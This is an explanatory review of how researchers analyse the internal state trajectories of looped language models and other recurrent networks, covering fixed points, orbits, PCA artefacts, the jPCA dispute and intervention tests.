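The coda is the readout. With r = 32 passes, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers using only eight layers of weights. It has 3.5 billion parameters, and its training used a random number of passes, averaging 32. The same input e enters at every pass, so the dynamics are autonomous. A fixed point is a state s* that satisfies s* = R(e, s*).

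Each token has a state of 5,280 numbers, which traces a path as it changes with each pass through the repeated layers. The final states of successive tokens form a second path along the text. By default, the model starts each new token from fresh random values, and earlier tokens affect it only through attention, which lets one token's update use the states of others. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two passes on average.

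Attention makes the path of a single token harder to interpret. The block updates all the tokens together, so the complete state for a text of 100 tokens has 528,000 numbers, or 5,280 per token. One token's path can return to an earlier point in all 5,280 dimensions and then continue differently, because the states of earlier tokens may have changed.

### Settling, orbits and sliders

Geiping and colleagues recorded the paths of all the tokens in a text, applied PCA to the pooled states, and plotted selected tokens along the first six components. Many tokens converged to a fixed point. Others fell into loops, which the researchers call orbits. The token "3" did this in a question about a three-egg omelette from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The token "wrong" in an unsafe question drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a slider. The same kinds of motion appeared when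 they restarted the model from different random values, so the patterns don't depend on a particular starting state.

The researchers suggest that orbits might work like the periodic patterns others had found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic, although orbits also appeared on words such as "makes" and "thinks". They also suggest that a slider could count the passes, which is plausible because the block doesn't receive the pass number. They had tried designs that supplied it, but those models failed to extrapolate to more passes. They support both suggestions with only a few plotted examples and didn't test whether later computation depends on the motion.

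A slider could also be a state that is converging slowly. If its displacement from a fixed point is multiplied by 0.999 on each pass, the state covers only 12% of the distance in 128 passes, moving in a straight line at almost constant speed. Geiping and colleagues used the state after 128 passes as an approximate limit, so the measured distance reaches zero at pass 128 even for a path that would have kept going. The shape of the distance curve is more useful evidence. For a converging path, the distance usually drops early and then levels off near zero, while for a steady drift it falls in a straight line.

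### Steps that shrink and turn

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, measured the steps between states. They trained one model of about the size of GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768 numbers per state. Layer 4 looped by itself, layers 5 and 6 looped as a pair, and layer 7 looped by itself. For each pass k they calculated the step

Δₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ

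and then its length and the cosine of its angle to the previous step. The steps shrank quickly, typically within 5 to 10 passes. Late in training, the average cosine settled at about 0.5 to 0.65.

Pappone and colleagues describe the steps as increasingly orthogonal and the path as a spiral. "Increasingly orthogonal" is too strong, since perpendicular steps have a cosine of zero and these cosines correspond to turns of about 50 to 60 degrees. If a single rotating pattern produced them, a full turn would take six or seven passes, so the state would complete roughly one turn before its steps became small. The average cosine doesn't prove rotation, because it could combine tokens whose steps keep the same direction with others whose steps turn at right angles.

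The jumps from one looped group to the next were much larger than the average step within a group. How many times larger they were depends partly on the number of passes, because once the steps have shrunk, each extra pass lowers the average step size.

The late steps seem to matter little for the output. Pappone and colleagues stopped the loop when the size of the difference between successive steps, |Δₖ − Δₖ₋₁|, stayed below a threshold for two passes. Raising the threshold from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and hardly affected the quality of the predictions. A rule based on step length alone gave worse predictions at thresholds above 10⁻³. When successive steps have equal length and turn by 60 degrees, the two measures are equal, so the two-pass requirement may explain part of the difference in quality.

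### One fixed point per layer

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four models on 256 questions from GSM8K in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. The models were Huginn-0125, a version of Llama that other researchers converted into a looped model after its ordinary training, Parcae with 770 million parameters, and Ouro with 1.4 billion. Blayney and colleagues recorded the state after every layer and measured its distance from the same layer's state on pass 128. The distance fell rapidly in the first three models, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

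When a looped model settles, each layer in the block can have a different fixed point. Suppose a block has two layers and a state of one number. The first layer maps x to 0.5x + 3, and the second subtracts 1. A full pass maps x to 0.5x + 2, which leaves 4 unchanged. Within that pass, the first layer turns 4 into 5, and the second turns 5 back into 4. The state therefore appears constant at 4 if a researcher records it once per pass, but alternates between 4 and 5 if they record it after every layer.

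The same reasoning holds for any number of layers. If a full pass returns a state to itself, a pass that begins at the second layer returns the first layer's output to itself, and so on for each layer in the block. In a PCA plot of the converted Llama, later passes retrace the same loop from layer to layer. This loop differs from the limit cycles described earlier because a different layer makes each move, rather than one unchanging rule. An orbit of the kind that Geiping and colleagues described is still visible when the researcher records only one state per pass.

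Unlike the blocks of the other three models, Ouro's block doesn't receive the embedded input again at each pass. Ouro was also trained with only four passes, so 128 passes is far outside its training conditions. To separate the effects of design and training, Blayney and colleagues ran untrained 12-layer models with five random seeds per design. Every design was unstable without repeated input, and most settled when the input was repeated, but one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers, which rescale the state, remained unstable.

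They then trained small Parcae models in which a number ρ multiplies the part of the state carried directly to the next pass. Training used eight passes on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 0.25, the model predicted text about equally well when it ran for longer. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the trained range. This is better evidence that stability helps with extra passes than a comparison of Ouro with Huginn-0125, which differ in many other ways.

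### How often orbits occur

Blayney and colleagues also counted orbits and sliders across all the tokens in the GSM8K test questions. The rate depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before the question. These are the figures for Huginn-0125:

| System prompt | Tokens that did not settle | Tokens in orbit | Questions with at least one unsettled token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.76% |
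| Short, about maths | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Long description of a persona | 0.14% | 0.13% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.83% |

Geiping and colleagues had used the long persona prompt for their orbit plots, which helps explain why they found orbits so readily. Padding of the same length had a smaller effect, so the prompt's content must matter as well as its length. In the converted Llama, the share of unsettled tokens rounded to 0.00% with every prompt.

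This count defines "settled" loosely. A token qualifies if its state has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its final state on 90% of the passes, which allows an angle of up to 18 degrees. A state could circle a centre in a plane perpendicular to the line from the origin to the centre, with a radius of up to 16% of the centre's distance from the origin, and still count as settled. The same circle could look large in a PCA plot because PCA subtracts the mean. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and warn that the exact rates depend on them, though unsettled tokens were rare at every setting they tried. Large orbits are therefore rare in these models on these questions, but small ones may be more common.

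They also looked at the question that produced the largest orbit in Huginn-0125. The attention patterns varied somewhat as the state moved around the orbit, but each layer spread its attention over the text in much the same way on every pass. The orbit didn't disrupt this part of the computation, although that doesn't show whether the orbit contributed anything.

### Removing an oscillation

To find out whether an oscillation matters, researchers have to change it and let the model keep running. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) did this with two models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM, 7 million parameters) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM, 27 million). Neither is a language model, but both repeat a block of layers as looped language models do.

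Park and Rusch located fixed points that decode to the correct solution, then used the Jacobian at each one to find the slowest-fading pattern of activity. They kept the cases in which this pattern oscillates. In FPRM, it flips from one side to the other at almost every pass, with a median angle of 179.7 degrees. In HRM, it turns by a median of 3.9 degrees per update, so a full turn takes about 92 updates.

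For a flipping pattern, let u be its size and e the rest of the displacement from the solution. Near the fixed point,

u(t+1) = −r u(t)

e(t+1) = A e(t) + b u(t)

where r is slightly below 1, A describes how the rest of the state would evolve by itself, and b describes how strongly the oscillation drives it. The second equation has the solution

e(t) = Aᵗ (e(0) − P u(0)) + P (−r)ᵗ u(0), with P = −(rI + A)⁻¹ b

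The first term fades at the rate set by A. The second fades only as fast as the oscillation, so anything driven by a slowly fading oscillation also settles slowly. For example, if e is a single number, A = 0.5, b = 1, r = 0.95 and both starting values are 1, e takes 128 steps to come within 0.001 of zero and stay there, compared with 10 steps without the oscillation.

In the experiment, Park and Rusch waited until a run was close enough to the solution z* for the linear approximation to hold. They then replaced the state once with

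z = z* + e₀ + α U u₀

where e₀ and u₀ are the two parts of the displacement at that moment, and U gives the direction, or the pair of directions, of the oscillating coordinate. They set α to 1, ½ or 0, which keeps, halves or removes the oscillation, and left e₀ exactly as it was. After this single change, the model ran on with its original update.

The linear equations predict how the rest of the state will respond from only the Jacobian and the displacement at the moment of the change. The measured responses closely matched the predictions in both models. Halving the oscillation halved its main effect on the rest of the state but did not change the rate of decay. Removing the oscillation made the state settle sooner, by about the predicted number of steps, and did not change the decoded answer in FPRM. In a related analysis, removing the slowest pattern's contribution reduced the median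 settling time from 218 to 162 layer evaluations in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM.

In a linear system, removing the slowest pattern must make the system settle faster, and Park and Rusch had selected cases where that pattern oscillates. The informative findings are that the full nonlinear models closely followed the linear prediction and that the removal didn't change the answer. The method isn't a practical shortcut, because calculating the displacement requires knowing the solution.

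### When the same motion is useful

Park and Rusch also suppressed the oscillation in FPRM before the model had reached an answer. No nearby solution was available at that stage, so they estimated an alternating direction from the preceding updates. From a chosen pass onward, they halved the component of each update along this direction, starting either before or after the decoded answer had stopped changing. As a control, they removed the same amount of movement along a direction that didn't alternate.

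| Suppression | Change in final accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation, before the answer stabilised | −5.9 | −13.1 to −0.6 |
| Control direction, before the answer stabilised | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Oscillation, after the answer stabilised | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.0 |

Early suppression also made the answer take longer to stop changing. Comparing early with late suppression is the right way to judge the role of timing, because the single removal near a solution used a different direction and a different kind of change. The evidence that alternation itself matters is weaker, because the intervals for the oscillation and the control overlap, and Park and Rusch compared each intervention with the unmodified run instead of with the other.

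A small example shows how the timing can make such a difference. Let the sign of x be the answer, and let

x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t) + u(t)), u(t+1) = −0.9 u(t)

Once u has faded, x has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96. If x starts at −0.1 and u at 0.5, x becomes 0.29, 0.13, 0.58, 0.67 and 0.93, then settles on the positive answer. Halving u at the start, or setting it to zero, makes x settle on the negative answer. Setting u to zero after the fifth step keeps the answer positive and makes x settle much faster, because without u, x near its fixed point loses about 83% of its remaining distance to that point at each step, whereas u shrinks by 10% per step.

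At the start, x is close to the boundary between two basins, and a small push decides which one it enters. After five steps it is well inside one of them, and the same oscillation only makes it wobble around a point it will reach anyway. If the wobble is too small to change which answer scores highest, it doesn't affect a readout that picks that answer. FPRM is far more complicated, and Park and Rusch didn't show that the oscillation selects a basin there, so the example shows only that their early and late results are compatible.

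Observing an oscillation doesn't reveal whether the computation depends on it, so Park and Rusch designed a model, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), in which certain rotations can't matter. QRR represents each token's state as a list of complex numbers. Rotating all of a token's numbers by the same angle doesn't affect the output, and the next update preserves the rotation without changing anything else. The model can therefore stop once its state changes only by such rotations. Other oscillations can still affect the answer.

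### Settled and wrong, moving and right

A model that stops when its state settles can stop on a wrong answer. When Park and Rusch ran FPRM with its own stopping rule on difficult Sudoku puzzles, it stopped on all of them, and 8.9% of its answers were wrong. FPRM has a controller that damps its steps when the state oscillates, so some of these stops may reflect the damping rather than a true fixed point. QRR stopped on 98.0% of the puzzles, and 0.1% of those answers were wrong. On mazes with a single solution path, the two models' error rates were much closer, at 1.8% and 1.5%.

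In *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026) ran a model called EqR, short for equilibrium reasoners, on 1,000 mazes for 512 passes each. They counted a state as settled if its relative change was below 0.05 at each of the last 64 passes. By this measure, 14.7% of the runs were still moving.

Of the settled runs, 98.5% gave the correct path throughout the last 64 passes, and 1.5%, about 13 mazes, gave the same wrong path throughout. Of the 147 moving runs, 16.3%, about 24, gave the correct path at every one of those passes, and most of the others kept changing their answers. Settling is therefore good evidence of a correct answer in this model, but not proof, and a run that keeps moving may still be correct. On Sudoku, the share of settled runs that were correct rounded to 100.0%, so how reliably settling indicates a correct answer depends on the task as well as the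 model.

It is less reliable on problems unlike those in training. Inui and colleagues also tested a convolutional network that other researchers had trained on small mazes whose starting cell had one exit. It solved all 104 test mazes of that type, including some much larger than the training mazes. When the starting cell had three exits, it gave the same wrong answer from pass 4,900 to pass 5,000 on 57.9% of 95 mazes. An answer can therefore be constant after thousands of passes and still be wrong, although this test did not measure whether the network's state was also constant.

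The readout also affects whether a moving state gives a correct answer. Inui and colleagues retrained only EqR's readout to answer from the average of the model's outputs over all the passes so far, which left the paths unchanged. On the mazes where the state kept moving, the share of steady correct answers rose from 16.3% to 51.7%. On the Sudoku puzzles where the state kept moving, that share barely changed, and 79.7% of the runs now gave steady wrong answers. Some of this steadiness is automatic, because after 1,000 passes one new output barely changes the average.

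Inui and colleagues also trained whole models with the averaged readout. In a smaller version, the state kept moving in about half of the runs on both tasks, though the proportion varied widely between training seeds. Over 97% of the moving runs gave a steady correct answer, so these models can solve puzzles without settling. Because the readout draws each answer from the whole path, the result doesn't show that each state along the path would decode correctly.

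### Colouring a plane by its answers

Inui and colleagues plot EqR's state on a maze as it circles in the plane of the first two principal components. Shaded regions mark roughly where the decoded path is correct or incorrect. The loop passes through both, which illustrates why the answer keeps changing, but the shading, unlike the loop, also covers points that the model never reached.

The simplest way to colour such points is to set every other component to its mean and apply the readout. The colours, like flow arrows drawn on such a plane, can mislead if the omitted components matter, even when those components account for little of the variance.

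Take a path whose first three components are

p₁ = cos θ, p₂ = 0.8 sin θ, p₃ = 0.2 cos 2θ

and suppose that the answer is correct whenever p₁ + 10p₃ is positive. The first two components hold 97.6% of the variance. With p₃ fixed at its mean of zero, the right half of the plane is coloured correct and the left half incorrect. At the far left of the loop, however, p₁ is −1 and p₃ is 0.2, so the real score is 1 and the answer is correct. Over a full lap, the colour disagrees with the real answer 38% of the time.

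For EqR's mazes, the readout uses about 115,000 numbers, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer incorrect, so small components omitted from the plot could easily affect whether the answer is correct. It is safer to colour each visited state by the answer decoded from all of its values. To check the regions between those states, a researcher can fill in the omitted components with values from nearby visited states instead of the mean, and see whether the boundaries move.

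## Shapes that the analysis can create by itself

A projection can mislead by leaving out components that matter. It can also show arches, loops and waves that would appear for a very wide range of data, because PCA turns slow or smooth change into regular curves. The plotted states are real, but the shape they form is weak evidence about the network that produced them.

### Random walks become cosines

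Suppose that a state moves at random, adding an independent vector ξ with mean zero at each step:

h(t) = h(t−1) + ξ(t)

Nothing in this rule rotates or oscillates. Yet Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in many dimensions all long walks of this kind have the same PCA plot. Component k holds about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which gives 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. Over n steps, the state's coordinate along component k follows

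pₖ(t) ∝ (1/k) cos(πkt/n)

This happens because independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If every step has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives a squared distance of about |t − s| between the states at times s and t, whichever directions the walk took. PCA coordinates depend only on the distances between states, apart from arbitrary signs, so all such walks produce nearly the same plot.

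To see why it consists of cosines, put the centred states in a table X with one row per time step. The matrix G = XXᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX, which is the covariance matrix multiplied by n, and its eigenvectors are the time courses of the components. Let D be the operation that subtracts each row from the next. DX is then the list of steps, and since these are perpendicular and have length 1,

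D G Dᵀ = I

For time courses with mean zero, G is therefore the inverse of DᵀD. Away from the ends of the run, DᵀD replaces each value c(t) with 2c(t) − c(t−1) − c(t+1). This changes the size of a cosine but not its shape:

2 cos(at) − cos(a(t−1)) − cos(a(t+1)) = 2(1 − cos a) cos(at)

The ends of the run allow only waves with a whole number of half-cycles, so a = πk/n. For small a, 2(1 − cos a) is close to a², so its reciprocal, the eigenvalue of G, is about n²/(π²k²). The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so dividing each eigenvalue by the total gives a share of about 6/(π²k²).

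Along the first component, the walk appears to travel steadily from one side to the other. Along the second, it goes out and comes back, so a plot of the two is an arch. A plot of the second against the third crosses itself, because the state passes through the same point one-sixth and five-sixths of the way through the run. In a walk of 1,000 steps, those two states are about 26 step lengths apart in the full space.

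Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the result closely matched these curves. Their proof assumes many more dimensions than steps, which is rarely true of a recurrent network. However, the first few cosines also appear in longer walks, as long as the randomness is spread over many directions. If successive steps tend to point the same way, the leading components account for even more of the variance in a run of limited length.

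Most networks also forget, which keeps the state from wandering off indefinitely. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein model this with

h(t) = (1 − α) h(t−1) + ξ(t)

where the memory lasts about 1/α steps. The components are still waves, but their shares depend on the length of the run. With α = 0.01, the first component holds more than half of the variance in a run of 100 steps and only about 2% in a run of 10,000. A short run is therefore more likely to produce a misleading arch.

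The rule has a single stable fixed point at the origin, but noise in many directions keeps this state away from it. In the long run, the state stays at a nearly constant distance from the origin, about 7.1 step lengths for α = 0.01. Someone who measured only that distance might wrongly suspect a ring-shaped attractor.

If the walk also has a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the others remain waves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found a similar distribution of variance in the weights of networks during training. These patterns affect how researchers read the turning points of such curves. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied PCA to the outputs of transformers as they changed during training. It treated a trend in the plot as meaningful only because the trend agreed with the models' error on unfamiliar inputs,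 which the researchers had measured without PCA.

### Phantom oscillations

The same effect can occur without random steps. If the similarity between two states depends only on the time between them, waves are again the natural components, because shifting a wave in time gives another wave of the same frequency. If that similarity also fades smoothly as the time between states grows, slow waves hold more variance than fast ones. Shinn (2023) called these patterns "phantom oscillations" in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*.

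Small differences in timing between units can also produce them. Suppose that every unit gives the same bell-shaped response z(t), but unit i has its own strength aᵢ and its own small time shift τᵢ. As *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows, the activity is then approximately

hᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t)

where z′ is the rate of change of z. The second term adds a new direction to what would otherwise be movement along a line. If the shifts are independent of the strengths and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation half that of the bell curve, the first three components of a large population hold about 90%, 9% and 1% of the variance. Plotted along the first two, the state leaves its resting point, goes around a loop and returns, although each unit has only risen and fallen once.

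The demixed PCA study used this expansion to explain two of its components, which resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The researchers thought these components were probably artefacts, because they had pooled neurons from recording sessions in which responses began at slightly different times. In an artificial network, all the units come from the same run, so any lag between them is real. A delay that affects every unit equally doesn't create a loop, because the state still moves back and forth along one line.

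*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes how to recognise phantom oscillations. Each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. In the paper's networks, which were trained on the properties of atomic nuclei, the learned vectors for even and odd numbers of protons formed separate groups along the first two components. This is good evidence against an artefact, because smoothness favours slow change, whereas an even–odd pattern reverses at every step. The paper also cites periodicity, which is weaker evidence because phantom oscillations are periodic too.

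Dyer and Kording (2023) accept the warning and extend it to other methods in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper. They illustrate the problem with three data sets that have identical principal components: a Gaussian cloud, several clusters, and points that trace the outline of a dinosaur. They suggest models that fit the real structure of the data better, for example by recognising a pattern whenever it occurs. But more flexible models can overfit, and Dyer and Kording doubt that complex brain data always have a simple description. Researchers who study artificial networks have an advantage because they know the update rule and can check a proposed description against it.

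### A bump travelling around a ring

A chain of units that fire in turn also produces smooth curves. Place 100 units evenly around a ring, with unit i at angle φᵢ, and move a bump of activity around it at constant speed. When the centre of the bump is at angle θ, the activity of unit i is

hᵢ = exp(−(θ − φᵢ)² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.5 radians

where θ − φᵢ is measured the shorter way around the ring. Each unit is above half its peak activity for about 19% of a lap.

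The covariance between two units depends only on the angle between them, so the components are sines and cosines around the ring, with one pair for each whole number k of waves. The variance of a pair is proportional to exp(−k²σ²), which is 0.779, 0.368, 0.105 and 0.018 for the first four pairs. The first two components therefore capture about 61% of the total variance, and the first four capture about 90%.

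Along the first two components, the path is a perfect circle. Along the next two it is a smaller circle, which the state completes twice per lap. At least three kinds of network could produce this plot:

- In one, each group of units excites the next group around the ring.
- In another, the units have no recurrent connections, and an external input activates them in turn.
- The third is a two-dimensional oscillator. The summed input to unit i is 4 cos(θ − φᵢ), so the summed inputs of all the units lie in a plane. An exponential activation function then turns this broad wave into a narrow bump.

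In the oscillator, the first two components of the activity explain about 64% of the variance, and the first four explain about 91%. The Gaussian bump gives such similar figures that a reader could not identify the mechanism from the circle or the number of components.

A closed curve can come from a sequence that the network produces only once, even if the chain of units does not form a ring. If the bump passes once from the first unit to the last, the path is an open arch. But if all the units are also silent before and after it passes, the path starts and ends at the same state and closes into a loop.

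Such a circle can still show how far a sequence has progressed, whichever mechanism produces the sequence. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex* measured this progress by the angle around the ring that the activity formed in the plane of the first two components.

### The dispute over jPCA

Churchland and colleagues used jPCA to argue that the motor cortex generates reaches as a dynamical system. The Simons Foundation (2020) summarised the finding as showing that the rules governing the population were rotational. A rotating path doesn't establish that the rules are rotational, because the travelling bump also produces one.

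Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, reanalysed one of the original data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They sorted the neurons by the time of their peak activity, averaged over all reaches. In this order, the neurons' activity formed a wave, and roughly the same order held for individual reaches. The researchers then divided the neurons into early, middle and late groups, plotted the groups' average activities against one another, and obtained curved paths without jPCA.

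They then shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron, which broke the link between the neurons' responses to any particular reach but kept the time at which each neuron usually fired. The paths along the first three principal components no longer grouped by reach but stayed curved. The curvature therefore depended on a shared order of firing, not on how the neurons' responses varied together from reach to reach.

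However, jPCA with its default settings returned only noise on the shuffled data. It also failed on a simulated wave in which every neuron had a random response strength for each reach. It failed because it subtracts each neuron's average over all reaches. When the wave has the same timing on every reach, this leaves only random differences in strength.

Lebedev and colleagues restored the circles by delaying the wave in some of the reaches, so that the subtraction no longer removed it. Turning off the subtraction also restored them. When all the simulated neurons fired simultaneously, jPCA found no circles with or without the subtraction.

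These results support the critics in showing that a population can produce jPCA circles without an oscillator or any realistic features of the motor cortex. They also support the original authors, because the simplest kind of ordered firing, with the same timing in every condition, doesn't produce circles under the default analysis, so the subtraction works as intended in this case. Lebedev and colleagues object that the subtraction changes the quantity being modelled, since the equation then describes departures from an average rather than the firing rates themselves.

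A consistent firing order also turns the state in the same direction for every reach, so the shared direction that Churchland and colleagues observed can't distinguish the two explanations. The simulated neurons they used as controls don't cover every population that encodes features of the movement. According to Lebedev and colleagues, *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* simulated direction-tuned neurons and found rotations when these neurons responded in a consistent order, although it favoured the dynamical explanation overall.

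Another of the critics' arguments is less convincing. They used linear regression to map the recorded activity onto a circle and a figure of eight, and the fits also worked on reaches left out of the fitting. This shows that the activity carries information about elapsed time, from which a regression can construct many smooth curves. But the critics gave the regression the shape to produce, whereas jPCA receives no target path and its six-dimensional rotation matrix has only 15 free entries.

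The paths in the reanalysis do rotate, but the rotation may have several causes. This reading is more accurate than that of Dyer and Kording, who cite the reanalysis as evidence that jPCA can find rotational dynamics that don't exist. For two units with wave-like activity, a circle in the plot is equivalent to a time lag of a quarter-cycle. As Lebedev and colleagues point out, the lag could come from direct connections, a common input or successive stages of processing. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* supports describing the rotation as a time lag, reporting that travelling waves consistently accounted for the rotations in several recordings.

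Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) proposed a different kind of control. As *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* (2018) explains, it tests whether a population pattern is just what one would expect from simpler features of the neurons' responses. Researchers generate surrogate data that keep those features, such as the correlations between neurons, but are otherwise random. They then run the same analysis on the surrogates. These can show some rotation themselves, so only rotation beyond that level needs a further explanation.

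This comparison still can't show what caused a travelling wave. If the bump on the ring moved backward, the path would rotate the other way, but the correlation between any two units at the same moment would stay the same. Same-time correlations therefore don't determine the direction of travel, so a wave can exceed the surrogates whether recurrent connections or an external input produced it.

### Controls for a trained network

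No single control covers all of these problems, because each one removes a different possible source of the shape.

| Control | What it can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network with the same inputs | The inputs and the network's design are enough to produce the shape | A learned pattern that has no effect on the output |
| Shuffled or surrogate data | The features kept in the surrogates are enough | Ordered activity due to a shared input |
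| Random planes | Most projections would show the same relationship | A plane that the researcher chose because it showed the relationship |
| Held-out trials | The axes fit accidents of the original trials | A regular shape that any smooth data would produce |
| Returns measured in the full state space | The path only seems to come back because of the projection | A loop that a repeating input drives |

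An untrained network is a fair comparison only if its activity is similar in size to the trained network's and lasts about as long. With weak random weights, activity dies out within a few steps, so almost any trained network will look more organised. The researcher can scale the random weights to avoid this, and should use several random seeds.

Shuffling needs similar care, because the result depends on what the shuffle preserves. Suppose a researcher shifts the activity of each unit in the travelling bump by a random amount of time, wrapping the end around to the beginning. The units still peak at times spread over the lap, so they form another bump that travels through them in a different order, and PCA shows almost the same circle. This control shows that the circle requires only smooth, repeating activity with different timing in each unit, but it doesn't test whether the original order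 matters. To test that, the researcher would have to compare the order with something independent, such as the connection weights.

Random planes are useful when a researcher claims that a particular projection is special. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* introduced a method that searches for the plane with the most consistent rotation. It measures rotation by

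j = (x₁ − c₁)ẋ₂ − (x₂ − c₂)ẋ₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates in the plane and c is the centre. The sign of j gives the direction of rotation, and the method favours planes where j has a large average compared with its fluctuations. In recordings from resting mice, the chosen plane held only 0.6% of the variance, compared with 87% for the first two principal components.

The researchers then tested whether the state in this plane when a sound played predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever. The probability of a response changed across the plane with a gradient of 0.151, compared with 0.078 for the jPCA plane and 0.050 for the PCA plane. The gradient was close to the highest found among 2,000 random planes. Comparison with random planes is a fair test of the link with behaviour, because the method chose its plane using only activity at rest. It would not be a fair test of the rotation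 itself, because a search over all planes will find more rotation than a typical random plane has, even in noise. Testing the rotation would require repeating the whole search on surrogate data.

The same study found that the state in this plane predicted responses in held-out sessions better than a measure of arousal based on pupil size. Testing on held-out data guards against overfitting, but a successful prediction doesn't show that the chosen shape is a mechanism. Lebedev and colleagues chose a circle arbitrarily and produced it by regression, and it also carried over to new reaches.

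To check whether a path really returns, researchers can look for recurrence. Bruno, Frost and Humphries (2017), in *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion*, did this with recordings of 120 to 180 neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, after stimulating a nerve that triggers the rhythm for crawling. A moment t counts as recurrent if the state comes within a distance θ of its earlier position at some later time t + n:

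|x(t + n) − x(t)| < θ

The researchers set θ so that the closest 10% of all pairs of states counted as near. Some pairs will always qualify, even in a random walk, so recurrence proves nothing by itself. The evidence for a repeating rhythm is that recurrence times clustered at around 10 to 15 seconds in many of the 30 recordings. Stricter thresholds of 5% and 2% gave similar results.

Bruno and colleagues measured distances along the four to eight components needed to capture 80% of the variance. Two states could therefore count as close even if they differed along the components that hold the remaining 20%. In an artificial network, a researcher can measure distances across every unit, again leaving out pairs of neighbouring moments.

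They also tested whether repeated stimulation brought the population back to the same orbit. Projecting two runs onto common axes can make them look alike, so they compared the distance between runs with a control in which they shuffled which neuron produced which activity. The real runs were almost always closer to each other than the control runs were. In some recordings the state also strayed from the orbit and came back without further stimulation, which suggests an attractor more strongly than repetition does.

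Recurrence is more informative when a network receives constant input, because that input can't be what brings the state back. A researcher with access to the network can also push the state off its path directly instead of waiting for it to stray.

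## Testing whether the projected path carries the computation

When a network's state moves along a curve as the network tracks a position, a researcher could make three claims about the path. The first is that the path correlates with position, which recordings alone can establish. The second is that the network uses the path to choose its actions, which the researcher can show only by changing the path and watching the output. The third is that the path identifies the mechanism, meaning the connections and inputs that produce the motion and turn it into behaviour. This claim also requires ruling out other mechanisms that would produce the same path.

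Suppose two units both follow a position x, with activities 3x and x, and the readout uses only the second unit. Neither unit receives input from the other. A decoder can read x perfectly from the first unit, but silencing that unit doesn't change the output. The first principal component captures all the variance, and clamping it changes the output because it includes the second unit. The network therefore uses some of the activity along this component, but most of the component's weight is on the first unit, which doesn't affect the output.

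Researchers who study language models use similar tests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call part of a network necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it takes its values from a different reference run. They report that, in practice, a part small enough to be useful is rarely both. Removing a part can also have no effect even when the network normally uses it. For example, if a network normally uses two copies of a position but can work from either, clamping one changes nothing.

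### Clamping the leading components

Hawes and Nolan tested whether networks use such a path in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. Their agent moves along a track 200 units long and earns a reward for stopping between 95 and 105. At each step the network chooses to stop or go, and if it goes, its speed is drawn at random. The network receives this speed as input, along with signals for reward and for the dark boxes at either end of the track. On half the trials it also receives a cue inside the reward zone. Without the cue, it has to work out its location by adding up its speeds, which is called path integration. Trained agents still stopped in the right place when the researchers changed the speeds, so they weren't just counting steps.

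The main network has 512 ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. To intervene on the loop that the state follows along the first two principal components, Hawes and Nolan replaced chosen coordinates at every step and mapped the result back to the units:

h′(t) = h(t) + Σₖ (cₖ − pₖ(t)) vₖ

The sum runs over the clamped components, and cₖ is the value at which we hold component k. Setting cₖ to zero holds that component at its average. Both the next update and the layers that choose the action receive h′ instead of h.

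They first clamped components 1 and 2 at the values they normally take at a particular place on the track. The agent didn't stop anywhere on the track if that place was far from the reward zone, but stopped everywhere if it was in the zone or just before it. On trials with a cue, the agent responded to it only when the clamped location was close to the zone. This is strong evidence that the network uses the loop, because the position on the loop where the state is held predicts what the agent will do.

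But the loop isn't enough for good performance. Hawes and Nolan kept the first few components and held the rest at zero. Four components were enough to track location with slightly less accurate decoding, but the agent earned fewer rewards. Earning over 99% of rewards took 15 components, or more than 35 when speeds differed from those in training. These aren't necessarily the smallest possible numbers, because the researchers added components in order of variance, and the first 15 may include some the agent doesn't need.

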